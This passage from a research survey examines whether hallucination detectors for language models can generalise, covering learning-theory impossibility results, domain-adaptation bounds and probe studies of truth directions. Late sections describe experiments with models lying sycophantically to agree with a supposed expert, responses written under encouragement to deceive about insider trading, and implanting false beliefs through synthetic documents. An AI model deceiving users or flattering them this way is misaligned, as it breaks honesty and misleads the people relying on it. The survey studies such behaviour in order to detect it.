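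Karbasi and colleagues use the detector to eliminate candidates that are too large. They give it each remaining candidate as if that set were a language model's output. If K is the multiples of 4, for example, the multiples of 2 include the number 2, which is not in K, so a working detector must eventually flag that candidate as hallucinating. At each step the learner outputs the lowest-numbered candidate that fits the examples and that the detector currently passes. A candidate that fits forever contains K, and one that the detector passes forever lies inside K, so a candidate that does both is K. Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, so after some finite time all of them have failed for good.

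### What the impossibility result leaves out

The theorem covers detectors that learn only from true statements, so it doesn't apply to SAPLMA and most other probes, which learn from both true and false ones. The theorem also excludes a model's internal states, because the detector can only check which statements belong to G. If activations carry information about which statements are true, a probe can use evidence that is unavailable to the theorem's detector.

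The theorem also doesn't apply to single answers, which are what a hospital or law firm would want to check. In the same game, a detector can easily judge one fixed statement in the limit by calling it false until the opponent shows it, and true from then on. This verdict is right from the start if the statement is not in K, and otherwise becomes right when the opponent shows the statement, which eventually happens. The method would be useless in practice, because it calls every true statement false until someone confirms it, but it shows that the impossibility comes from having to judge an infinite set of outputs at once.

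The standard for a whole model is also strict, since one falsehood anywhere in G counts as hallucination. Every language model in use has produced at least one, so a detector that always outputs "hallucinates" would be right about all of them. Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the density of hallucinations is above some threshold. Detection would still fail in the example with the positive integers. The density is 1 if K is {1, …, n}, because all but n of the model's statements are false, and 0 if K is the full set. The opponent can use the same strategy against any threshold in between.

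Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, make a similar change for generation by allowing an algorithm to keep making errors forever, as long as the share of its outputs that are errors is at most β in the long run. Even β = 0, which allows endless errors if their share shrinks to zero, lets algorithms succeed on some collections where they could not with only finitely many errors. For every β above 0, the researchers found a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that error rate but no lower one. They also found a collection where, for any given algorithm, an opponent can prevent it from producing even one correct output. All the collections that separate these levels are too large to put in a numbered list, unlike those in the detection theorem.

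Theorem 2.1 resembles claim (a) because it establishes a worst case in which every detector of a certain kind fails. But that worst case doesn't involve a change of data. The opponent must eventually show every member of K, so there is no second source from which the detector has received no examples. The theorem therefore doesn't directly support (b) or (c).

### What labelled falsehoods change

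In Theorem 2.3, the more encouraging half of the result, the opponent now goes through every possible statement, true and false, and labels each one correctly. With these labels, detection in the limit is possible for every numbered collection of candidates.

The proof uses a simple detector that outputs "does not hallucinate" until the opponent shows a statement in G that is labelled false, and outputs "hallucinates" from then on. If G contains a falsehood, the opponent must eventually show it, so the final verdict is right. If G contains none, the detector never changes its verdict.

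This detector memorises labelled statements and does not generalise from one falsehood to another. If the only falsehood in G is the millionth statement that the opponent shows, the first 999,999 verdicts are wrong. Karbasi and colleagues take the theorem as support for training on human feedback, and it does show that negative examples carry information that positive ones lack. But the proof relies on someone having already labelled the statement in question, so it gives no reason to expect success on unlabelled statements.

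A better method for the same setting goes back to Gold's work. The learner names the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate disagrees with K about some statement, and the opponent eventually shows that statement, so after finitely many changes the learner settles on K. From then on it can judge statements it has never seen. This generalisation depends on having a list of candidates that is certain to include the exact set of all truths, which no one building a detector has. There is also no limit on how many labelled examples the learner might need.

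### A bound on errors in a new domain

Learning theorists study moves from one source of data to another under the name domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new source. Their examples were ordinary language tasks, such as adapting a spam filter to another person's email, but the result applies to any classifier with two outputs, including a detector with a fixed threshold:

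target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source is where the training data came from, and the target is where the new data comes from. An error rate is the share of examples the classifier gets wrong.

The divergence, d, measures how much the source and target data differ for classifiers of the chosen kind, such as linear probes. Two such classifiers can disagree with each other at different rates on the source and the target. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of classifiers. This gap ranges from 0 to 1 and requires no labels to measure.

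The last term, λ, shows whether one classifier could handle both sources. Among all classifiers of the chosen kind, find the one with the lowest sum of source error and target error. That sum is λ. (When researchers estimate d from a limited sample, the bound has one more term, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

The proof compares the detector, h, with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement rate on the target. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

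Suppose a detector has a source error of 0.10, half the divergence is 0.35 and λ is 0.05. The bound on its target error is then 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.50. If half the answers are hallucinations, tossing a coin also gives an error rate of 0.50, so the detector may be no better than chance. The bound is only an upper limit, though, and the true target error could be 0.05. If half the divergence were only 0.05, the bound would be 0.20, which would guarantee that the detector did better than chance.

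For probes, the divergence is likely to be large. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related measure by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the bound is loose if a classifier can easily do this from a model's internal representation. The Samsung team's linear probe could identify JSON prompts perfectly, so half the divergence between those tasks and the others would be about 1, and the bound would allow an error rate of 100%. The bound can't explain why the probes did badly, since it would have been just as high if they had done well.

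Reducing the divergence may not help. A designer could make the sources look alike by removing the directions in activation space that reveal the format, but this doesn't reduce λ. If no single classifier does well on both sources, the target error can remain high however similar they look. More flexible classifiers can lower λ by applying a different rule to each source, but they can also raise d by producing larger gaps in disagreement.

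Whether detectors can generalise depends most on λ, which nobody can calculate without labels from the target. If the two sources define hallucination differently, there may be no simple classifier that suits both. Training one probe on many domains together gives some evidence about λ, because a probe that does well on all of them shows that a shared rule exists.

The bound supports none of the three claims. Its guarantee is conditional, and (b) would be false if the sources look similar, one classifier suits both, and the detector does well on the first. The bound also concerns errors at a fixed threshold, which can rise while the AUROC stays the same.

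### Two detectors that training cannot tell apart

The bound might only show the weakness of simple methods. A cleverer learner could perhaps use unlabelled answers from the new data to work out how to adapt. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines a learner that has labelled examples from the training data and unlabelled examples from the new data. It also makes a helpful assumption called covariate shift, which means that the same input always has the same label in both datasets.

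They proved that this isn't enough. No learner can guarantee success if a good joint classifier exists but the divergence may be large, or if the divergence is small but there may be no good joint classifier. In either case, for every learner and every number of examples, there is a way to label the target data so that the learner has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. When the divergence is small and a good joint classifier exists, even simple learners succeed, with or without covariate shift.

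The proofs construct two possible worlds with the same source data and the same unlabelled target data. The worlds differ only in the target labels, which are opposite. The learner receives the same information in both worlds, so it cannot distinguish them. The error rates of any classifier it produces add up to 1 across the two worlds, so a classifier that is wrong on 10% of the target data in one world is wrong on 90% in the other.

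A small example shows how this could happen to a hallucination detector. Suppose every hallucinated answer in the training data is long and has low token probabilities, while every correct answer is short and has high ones. One detector flags answers with low probabilities, and another flags long answers. On the new source, each answer is either long with high probabilities or short with low ones.

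| Answer | Low probabilities? | Long? | Probability detector | Length detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, hallucinated | yes | yes | flags | flags |
| Training, correct | no | no | passes | passes |
| New source, first kind | yes | no | flags | passes |
| New source, second kind | no | yes | passes | flags |

The two detectors agree on all the training data, where both are perfect, and disagree on all the new data. If the hallucinations in the new source are the answers with low probabilities, the probability detector has an AUROC of 1 and the length detector has an AUROC of 0. If they are the long answers, the two values are swapped. Unlabelled answers from the new source would show that the long answers are no longer the ones with low probabilities, but not which feature to trust. Adding the two features together as a precaution would give all the new answers the same score, so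 the AUROC would be 0.5 in either case.

In the RAGTruth experiments, the format of the prompt may have played the part that length plays here.

*SIFT* (2026) proves a more general result for detectors that check whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If two mechanisms respond identically to every test a detector can run, the detector must give them the same score. A larger detector or more data from the same tests cannot distinguish them, but a new kind of information might. In the two-feature example, a single labelled answer that was short and had low probabilities could provide that information. Training data from more varied sources are more likely to include such an answer.

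Adapting a detector with unlabelled data can also make it worse. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues examined re-weighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. In a version of their example, one number between 0 and 1 describes each answer, and a detector flags every answer below some cut-off. The source answers are spread evenly over this range, and all are hallucinations except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The best cut-off for the source data is 0.7, which misses only the hallucinations above 0.9.

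Suppose all the target answers fall between 0.9 and 1. If they are hallucinations too, the original detector misses every one. Re-weighting gives more weight to the source examples above 0.9, which moves the cut-off to 1, so the new detector catches them all. But the people who labelled the target may have used a stricter definition of hallucination, under which all these answers are correct. Then the original detector makes no mistakes and the re-weighted one is always wrong. Without labels from the target, the designer cannot tell which case applies.

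However, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, under suitable assumptions, unlabelled data reduce the number of labelled source examples a learner needs.

These theorems come closest to proving claim (a). They show that no detector can be guaranteed to generalise if it has only labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another. But (a) is a weak claim, because any imperfect detector gives some correct answer a higher score than some hallucination. It would have an AUROC of 0 on a dataset made up of answers like those two.

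The theorems show that every learner fails on some target, but not that every learner fails on the targets people care about, so they do not establish (b). The same theorems apply to spam filters and to programs that label parts of speech, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that domain adaptation works in practice. It works because the two opposite worlds are rarely both realistic. What counts as a false statement doesn't reverse when a user moves from history questions to chemistry questions. Any proof that a detector transfers needs an assumption of this sort, and the theorem offered for SpikeScore, a detector based on sudden jumps in a model's uncertainty, includes one.

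### Theorems that models must hallucinate

Some better-known theorems are about whether models hallucinate, not whether anyone can detect it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) took a numbered list of models and defined a set of correct answers so that each model gets at least one question wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must hallucinate at a rate no smaller than the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. Karpowicz proved that when a model's components compete over a fact they share, no method of combining their partial knowledge can meet four conditions at once: report the knowledge truthfully, add no unearned confidence, keep every relevant component involved and give the best answer available. None of these theorems rules out a separate detector that works. Even if a model had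 to hallucinate in 5% of its answers, a detector with access to a good reference work could catch every hallucination.

Two arguments in this literature extend to detection, but only in the worst case. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a second model used as a detector is subject to the same theorem as the first, so it must also make infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes can still be rare. A detector that was wrong only on questions number 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many mistakes, but only seven in the first million questions. Karpowicz also argues that no internal signal can certify truth in the worst case, because the facts lie outside the model. He accepts that such signals may still be predictive on average, and an AUROC of 0.75 requires only that.

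Kalai and colleagues proved that generating text without errors is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors in a test they call Is-It-Valid. Half the statements in the test are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. A language model can take the test by classifying a statement as valid when it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold. They showed that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on the test, minus two corrections that are often small. If the corrections are small and the model misjudges 10% of the statements, about 20% or more of its own output will be errors.

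That seems to conflict with the game above, in which generating was easier. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can stick to a safe subset of the true statements, such as the negative integers, while one of Kalai and colleagues' corrections grows when a model's probabilities don't fit its training data. Their theorem sets no limit on detectors in general, since it covers only judgments based on the model's own probabilities. The test also uses random errors, whereas a real detector has to find errors that the model gave enough probability to generate.

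### A limit on confidence as a signal

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, proved a limit for detectors that flag answers in which the model has low confidence. They studied spurious correlations in the language model's own training data. For instance, people whose surnames end in "kov" are often born in Russia. A model that has learned this pattern may confidently give a Russian birthplace for someone it knows nothing about.

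The theorem concerns a much simpler learner than a language model. Each input is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In one region 99% of the labels are +1, and in another 99% are −1. Everywhere else the labels are random, so the learner can only memorise them. The learner is kernel interpolation, which fits a function exactly through all the training labels. This method approximates some very wide neural networks. The absolute value of the learner's output serves as its confidence, and the detector flags any output whose confidence is below a fixed threshold.

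The learner has a confidence of 1 on every training point. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, its confidence on new points in the random region approaches 0 as the training set grows. The detector can therefore distinguish facts the learner has memorised from ones it has never encountered there. But in the two patterned regions, confidence on new points approaches 0.98, the difference between 99% and 1%, so any threshold below 0.98 accepts these guesses.

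The paper also examines two changes to the learner. With a penalty for fitting noise, the learner cannot recognise its own training points in the random region, though it remains confident in the patterned regions. Making the learner extremely local, so that each training point affects only its immediate surroundings, makes detection trivial, but such a learner only stores its data and can predict almost nothing new. In this model, the guesses are hard to detect because the learner can generalise.

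Wang and colleagues count every confident guess about an unseen point as a hallucination. But 99% of the guesses in the patterned regions are correct, so only 1% are hallucinations if a hallucination has to be false. The limit on detecting that 1% is even stricter than the theorem requires. Whether a new point breaks the pattern is random, and the learner has no information about it. Its confidence is therefore unrelated to which guesses are wrong, and the AUROC within either region would be 0.5. A detector that read the learner's internal calculations would do no better, because they would contain no information about which guesses are wrong.

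The failure occurs even when the source of the data stays the same, so the result is not about out-of-distribution generalisation. It proves a version of (a) for detectors that rely on a fixed confidence threshold. How far it supports (b) depends on how many real hallucinations resemble these confident guesses and how many come with some sign of uncertainty in the model.

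## Whether an error leaves any trace that a detector could read

A detector can only find errors that affect something it reads. Wang and colleagues proved that in one simple learner, a confident guess that happens to break a strong pattern leaves no trace a detector could read. A more general argument supports a similar conclusion for language models, without assumptions about how they learn. How much this matters depends on how many hallucinations are errors of this kind.

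### The argument from missing information

The argument is about detectors that read only the model: its text, its token probabilities or its internal states. It has four steps:

1. A model's activations and answer depend on its weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to choose tokens.
2. The weights depend on the training data. A fact about the world can influence them only if it influenced those data.
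3. Two possible worlds can therefore differ in some fact and still produce the same training data. With the same prompt and random numbers, the model, its activations and its answer are identical in both.
4. A detector that reads only the model gives the same score in both worlds. The answer is true in one and false in the other, so any verdict based on that score is wrong in one of them.

Suppose an early encyclopedia misprinted a composer's year of birth as 1781 instead of 1787, and every later book and website copied the mistake. The model learns 1781 exactly as it would have learned the correct year. Or suppose a minister resigned the day after the training data ended. A model asked who holds the office will name her, and its activations can't reflect the resignation.

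*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes an experiment that resembles the case of the copied misprint. Models trained on invented documents containing false facts adopted those facts even when each document began with a notice that it was false. The notices weakened the implanted beliefs only when the facts were egregiously false.

Therefore, no detector of this kind can be right about every answer in every possible world, even on data from a familiar source, which is a version of claim (a), that every detector fails somewhere. But the same four steps apply to errors that are easy to detect. DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Kalai's birthday, and there is a possible world with the same training data in which he was born on that day. A detector that flagged the answer would be wrong in that world, but it would still be a good detector, because a model that gives a new date at each attempt is usually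 wrong. A detector's quality depends on how often answers with the same signals are true, not on whether a particular answer could have been true.

A detector can't learn that the minister resigned, but it could still learn that answers about current office-holders go out of date more often than answers about the heights of mountains, and score them accordingly.

### A cap on AUROC

Missing information does limit a detector if some hallucinations look exactly like correct answers, meaning that everything the detector reads has the same distribution in both groups. Let q be the share of hallucinations for which this is true. When the detector compares one of them with a random correct answer, it has an even chance of ordering the pair correctly. At best, it orders every pair involving the other hallucinations correctly. So:

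AUROC ≤ (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

This argument rules out a perfect detector but not a useful one. The highest possible AUROC is 0.8 when q is 0.4 and 0.75 when q is 0.5, and it falls to chance only when q is 1.

A hospital might still find the limit serious. Suppose 40% of hallucinations look correct (q = 0.4) and the hospital sets a threshold that flags 5% of correct answers. The detector will also flag only 5% of the hallucinations that look correct. Even if it catches all the others, it will find only 62% of all hallucinations.

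By the same formula, if a detector has an AUROC of A, then q is at most 2 × (1 − A) for the signals it reads on the dataset it was tested on. An AUROC of 0.85, for example, means that at most 30% of the hallucinations can look exactly like correct answers in those signals. A low AUROC doesn't set a minimum for q, because the detector may have missed a signal that was there.

### Whether a detector must already know the answer

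Some critics of detection argue that a detector needs the correct information to recognise a falsehood, and that a system with that information could have answered the question correctly in the first place. On this view, the lack of information that caused the error would also prevent anyone from detecting it.

A detector can measure uncertainty instead of truth. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, at least two must be wrong, and a detector can recognize this without knowing the real date. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) scored models' answers to 500 trivia questions by the probabilities that each model gave its own tokens. This score used no information about the right answers, yet its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76 for the five models with at least 410 million parameters, higher than the team's probes achieved. *Factual Self-Awareness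 in Language Models* (2025) reports directions in activation space that indicate, even before the model begins its answer, whether it will recall a fact correctly.

Another reply is that checking can be easier than answering. Thinking of a novelist who was born in Lisbon and trained as a vet is harder than checking whether a particular novelist fits that description. But *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that models that hallucinate less tend to be better at locating hallucinations in a text, probably because both tasks draw on the same memory of facts. A model that knows nothing about the novelist will struggle with either task.

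The detector can also have knowledge that the model lacks, without being better informed overall. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Even a smaller model can help a little. Combining a probe on Qwen2.5-7B with one on Llama-3.2-3B raised the AUROC on such errors from 0.83 to 0.85. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply to a detector that consults documents if one of those documents reports the minister's resignation, because that report exists in only one of the worlds.

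### Errors made in ignorance and errors made despite knowledge

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) showed in *HACK* that some hallucinations do not come from ignorance, contrary to another assumption in the critics' argument. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, asking each one six times. They counted a model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right, and as lacking it if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

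They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly six times and asked them again with different prompts. Some prompts asked for accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user or an ordinary request, and one told a story about a weak student taking a test. The models got between 4% and 14% of these questions wrong. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked it to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

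To check that the two kinds of error really differ, the team tried to correct them by steering. They took the difference between the average activations for correct answers and for hallucinations, and added it to the model's activations as it answered. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only when the model already has the knowledge. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of those made in ignorance. This supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained. (Roy and colleagues steered at a single layer and position, and corrected no hallucinations in any of seven models.)

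Errors that a model makes despite knowing the correct answer might be easier to detect, because the model holds information that conflicts with its answer. Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes to separate these errors from correct answers under one style of prompt, then tested them under another. Performance fell by less than 5%. This is encouraging, but the shift was mild because the language model and the source of the questions stayed the same, and for any two prompt styles, 29% to 47% of the errors were on the same questions. The model was also highly certain of its answer in 9% to 43% of the errors it made despite knowledge. Methods that rely on the model's certainty did much worse on these than on other errors, while probes did only slightly worse.

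The share of errors a model makes despite having the knowledge depends on how knowledge is tested. On TriviaQA, the *HACK* figures imply that Llama had the knowledge in only about one in ten of its errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, counted a model as having the knowledge if any rewording of the question or change of settings produced the right answer. By this more generous test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B had the knowledge in 62% of their errors. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since the models correctly answered only 13% to 17% of the rewordings of a typical question in this group.

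No rewording corrected another 36% of the errors. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed the models to say "I don't know", the models expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these questions, leaving 4% of the errors with neither a correction nor an expression of uncertainty. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of these remaining errors, compared with 36% of the errors that a rewording could correct. Among the uncertainty signals, those from internal states worked best on the errors that no rewording corrected.

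A model may also have learned something false, as with the copied misprint. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, put 47.6% of errors on TriviaQA in this group, but only 5.4% on ScientistQA, which asks which of two scientists fits a description. They warn that the labelling rules differed between datasets. If all the learned falsehoods on TriviaQA looked exactly like correct answers, a detector could score at most about 0.76. SAPLMA, the probe from the first section, scored 0.84 in the same study, so some of them must leave a trace, though it may only show that the question was difficult.

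Tong and colleagues also built a detector for errors in which a misleading phrase outweighs what the model knows. In one example, the model had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentioned Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, but excluded Clapton by ruling out anyone associated with an act called the All-Stars. The model still chose Clapton. The detector removes influential phrases and measures how the model's preference between the two candidates changes. On the ScientistQA questions for which Llama-3.1-8B had the knowledge, its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.67 for SAPLMA and 0.52 for semantic entropy. However, the detector is given both candidates, one of which is always correct, and users' questions rarely come with such a list.

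### Hallucinations that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues argued in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. For example, a model can learn to associate Barack Obama with Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text. This association can lead it to answer correctly that he began his political career there, but also to answer incorrectly that he was born there.

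The researchers gave two models 12,293 unfinished sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each sentence named a subject and left one fact to fill in. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

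Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers at every stage the team examined. The activations at the subject's name were about as large, as much information passed from the name to the end of the sentence, and the final activations largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster. A probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones. Using the probability of the answer token as the detector gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49, respectively.

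The similar attention patterns partly reflect the method, because Cheang and colleagues selected associated hallucinations for depending on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. They acknowledge this and treat the other measurements as independent support. Associated hallucinations were only 16% of LLaMA's errors, so the cap would have been 0.92 even if they had been impossible to detect. But they were more common for popular subjects, making up about 29% of errors for the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, which would lower the cap to about 0.85.

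Wang and colleagues tested the effect of associations directly by training small models on biographies of invented people and varying how strongly a surname predicted facts such as a birthplace. As the link grew stronger, detectors based on confidence and on internal states both got worse. They then tested existing models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, measuring association by how often the things named in the question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors did barely better than chance on the group with the strongest associations.

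Other researchers have looked for errors that resemble knowledge by sampling several answers and keeping wrong answers that stay the same. Tan and colleagues required all 16 answers to agree. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) required two out of three to agree. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models to calculate figures from company filings and kept the questions on which eight new samples all agreed with the original answer. In the table, output signals include agreement between samples, token probabilities and the model's own assessment of its answer.

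| Study | Share of all errors | AUROC from output signals | AUROC from internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues (associated) | 14–16% | 0.46–0.49 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Tan and colleagues (16 of 16 agree) | not reported | 0.36–0.75 | 0.69–0.86 |
| Darshan and colleagues (2 of 3 agree) | 16–77% | 0.34–0.55 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Wang (all 8 samples agree) | 13–62% | 0.55–0.63 | 0.68–0.77 |

Darshan and colleagues point out that the low scores for agreement between samples are partly circular, because the researchers chose these errors for their agreement. The internal signals are better evidence of whether anything remains to detect. Darshan and colleagues took theirs from diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. Their detector used when each token became fixed and the model's confidence around that moment. They conclude that repeated errors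 are "not inherently undetectable".

Wang's comparison is fairer because the correct answers also had to be unanimous. It also shows that a score above 0.5 can mislead. A probe on an untrained network with random weights reached 0.63 on a sample of the answers, using only surface features of the text. Some of the other probes' 0.68 to 0.77 may come from the same features.

Popular misconceptions are another test, since people repeat them widely in writing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that token probabilities barely separated true from false answers on TruthfulQA (AUROC 0.54), while their probe, DRIFT, reached 0.73. But a misconception is easier to detect than the copied misprint, because the training data usually include people correcting it.

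Internal states may add little to a good measure of uncertainty when all errors are considered together. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added hidden states to a detector that combined several output signals. This raised the AUROC by 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. The benefit can be larger for confident errors. On unanimous answers about company filings, Wang's probes beat a trained combination of output signals by 0.11 to 0.16.

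These results suggest that q is well below 1, at least for short factual answers. Applied in reverse to Cheang and colleagues' best probes, the cap implies that at most 62% of associated and 14% of unassociated hallucinations could look exactly like correct answers. Together, these make up at most 22% of LLaMA's errors, which gives a cap of 0.89. Missing information therefore provides little support for claim (b), that detectors must fail under ordinary shifts.

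However, those probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, so the trace they found may be specific to it. On repeated errors, Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on trivia questions and tested on school science questions, or the reverse. The AUROC of Wang's probes fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when they were trained on one set of questions about company filings and tested on another.

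## Whether models carry a general signal of truth

A probe may fail on new data because it learned a quirk of its training examples, even though the model carries a signal that would have worked. If so, we learn more from such failures about the training data than about language models, and they give little support to claim (b), that detectors must fail under ordinary shifts.

Researchers usually look for a general signal of truth in the form of a direction in a model's activation space. The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and the probe's score measures how far a text's activations lie along it. A domain-general direction would separate true statements from false ones in many domains.

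### One direction or many

Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA, averaged 83% accuracy on topics it had not seen, which suggested that it had learned a general signal of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt it on LLaMA 30b, where it classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly. Its accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

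*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) replied that models have a general truth direction, together with a second direction that reverses when a sentence is negated. The general direction separated true from false sentences, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier based on it averaged 94% accuracy on unseen topics.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on models' own answers on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. A probe trained on one dataset often beat chance on another but rarely beat a simple score based on the model's output values for each token. The clearest exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, so the team concluded that models have several "skill-specific" truth signals.

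A few months earlier, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained one linear probe on many datasets. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. Training on 41 datasets instead, none from the same kinds of task as those eight, raised the average to about 70%.

### How training can miss a general direction

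Negation is the clearest example of a probe missing a signal that was there. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activations for a sentence as:

activations ≈ μ + τ × G + τ × p × P

Here μ is the average for the sentence's topic and type, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. G is the general truth direction, and P is the direction that depends on negation.

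For ordinary sentences, true and false differ by 2(G + P), so nothing in a training set made only of these separates G from P. For negated sentences, the difference is 2(G − P). If a probe learns G + P, and G and P are at right angles, its scores for true and false negated sentences differ by 2(|G|² − |P|²). The probe still works if G is longer than P, falls to chance if they are equally long, and scores false sentences above true ones if P is longer. This would explain how accuracy could fall below 50%. Training on both kinds of sentence about the same topics cancels out P and leaves G.

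Levinstein and Herrmann had a broader objection, which this does not answer. A probe learns to predict labels, and many properties coincide with truth on any set of sentences that researchers can label with confidence. The probe might be detecting whether a sentence is true and contains no negation, true and easy to verify online, or true and commonly believed. More varied data can rule out some of these properties, as the negated sentences did. But researchers need uncontroversial sentences to get reliable labels, so they can't rule out every such property.

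This is a good reason to doubt that a probe has isolated truth, but a hallucination detector doesn't have to do that. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would misclassify unpopular truths, but could still have an AUROC well above 0.5 on ordinary questions.

### The truthfulness spectrum

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have general directions, task-specific directions, and others in between that work in only some domains. A probe trained on one domain may learn a mixture of all three, so its failure in other domains doesn't show that the general direction is missing.

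They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, using five types of truth:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true and false claims for every type except the ethical one, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. They placed each claim in the assistant's side of a conversation, averaged the layer 33 activations over its tokens, and trained a logistic regression on these averages.

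They also built two datasets about lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert favouring one answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the expert. In the matching honest response, the expert favoured the model's first answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest responses.

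The "expectation-inverted" dataset places Azaria and Mitchell's sentences after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false sentence is then what the user asked for, so the researchers label the true sentences as lies. Three other datasets, from earlier work, contain responses that models wrote when encouraged to deceive, for instance about insider trading.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any one of the five truth types also worked well on the other four and on some of the three deception datasets, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, as one might expect given its reversed labels. A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on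 a single domain. So there is a direction that fits every domain, even though training on one domain at a time did not find it.

This is the best argument that earlier failures came from the training data. It also applies to the Samsung experiments, where the probes were trained on at most three tasks from one dataset and did no better than chance on another.

### Why some probes transfer

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the angle between two probes' directions was a poor guide to whether one would work on the other's data. Researchers usually measure this angle with cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles. It was near 0 for most pairs of domains, including definitional and empirical truth, where transfer still reached an AUROC of 0.99.

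They used a version called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

The vectors a and b are the weights of the two probes. Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which shows how much the activations vary and which ones vary together. The ordinary cosine is the same formula without Σ.

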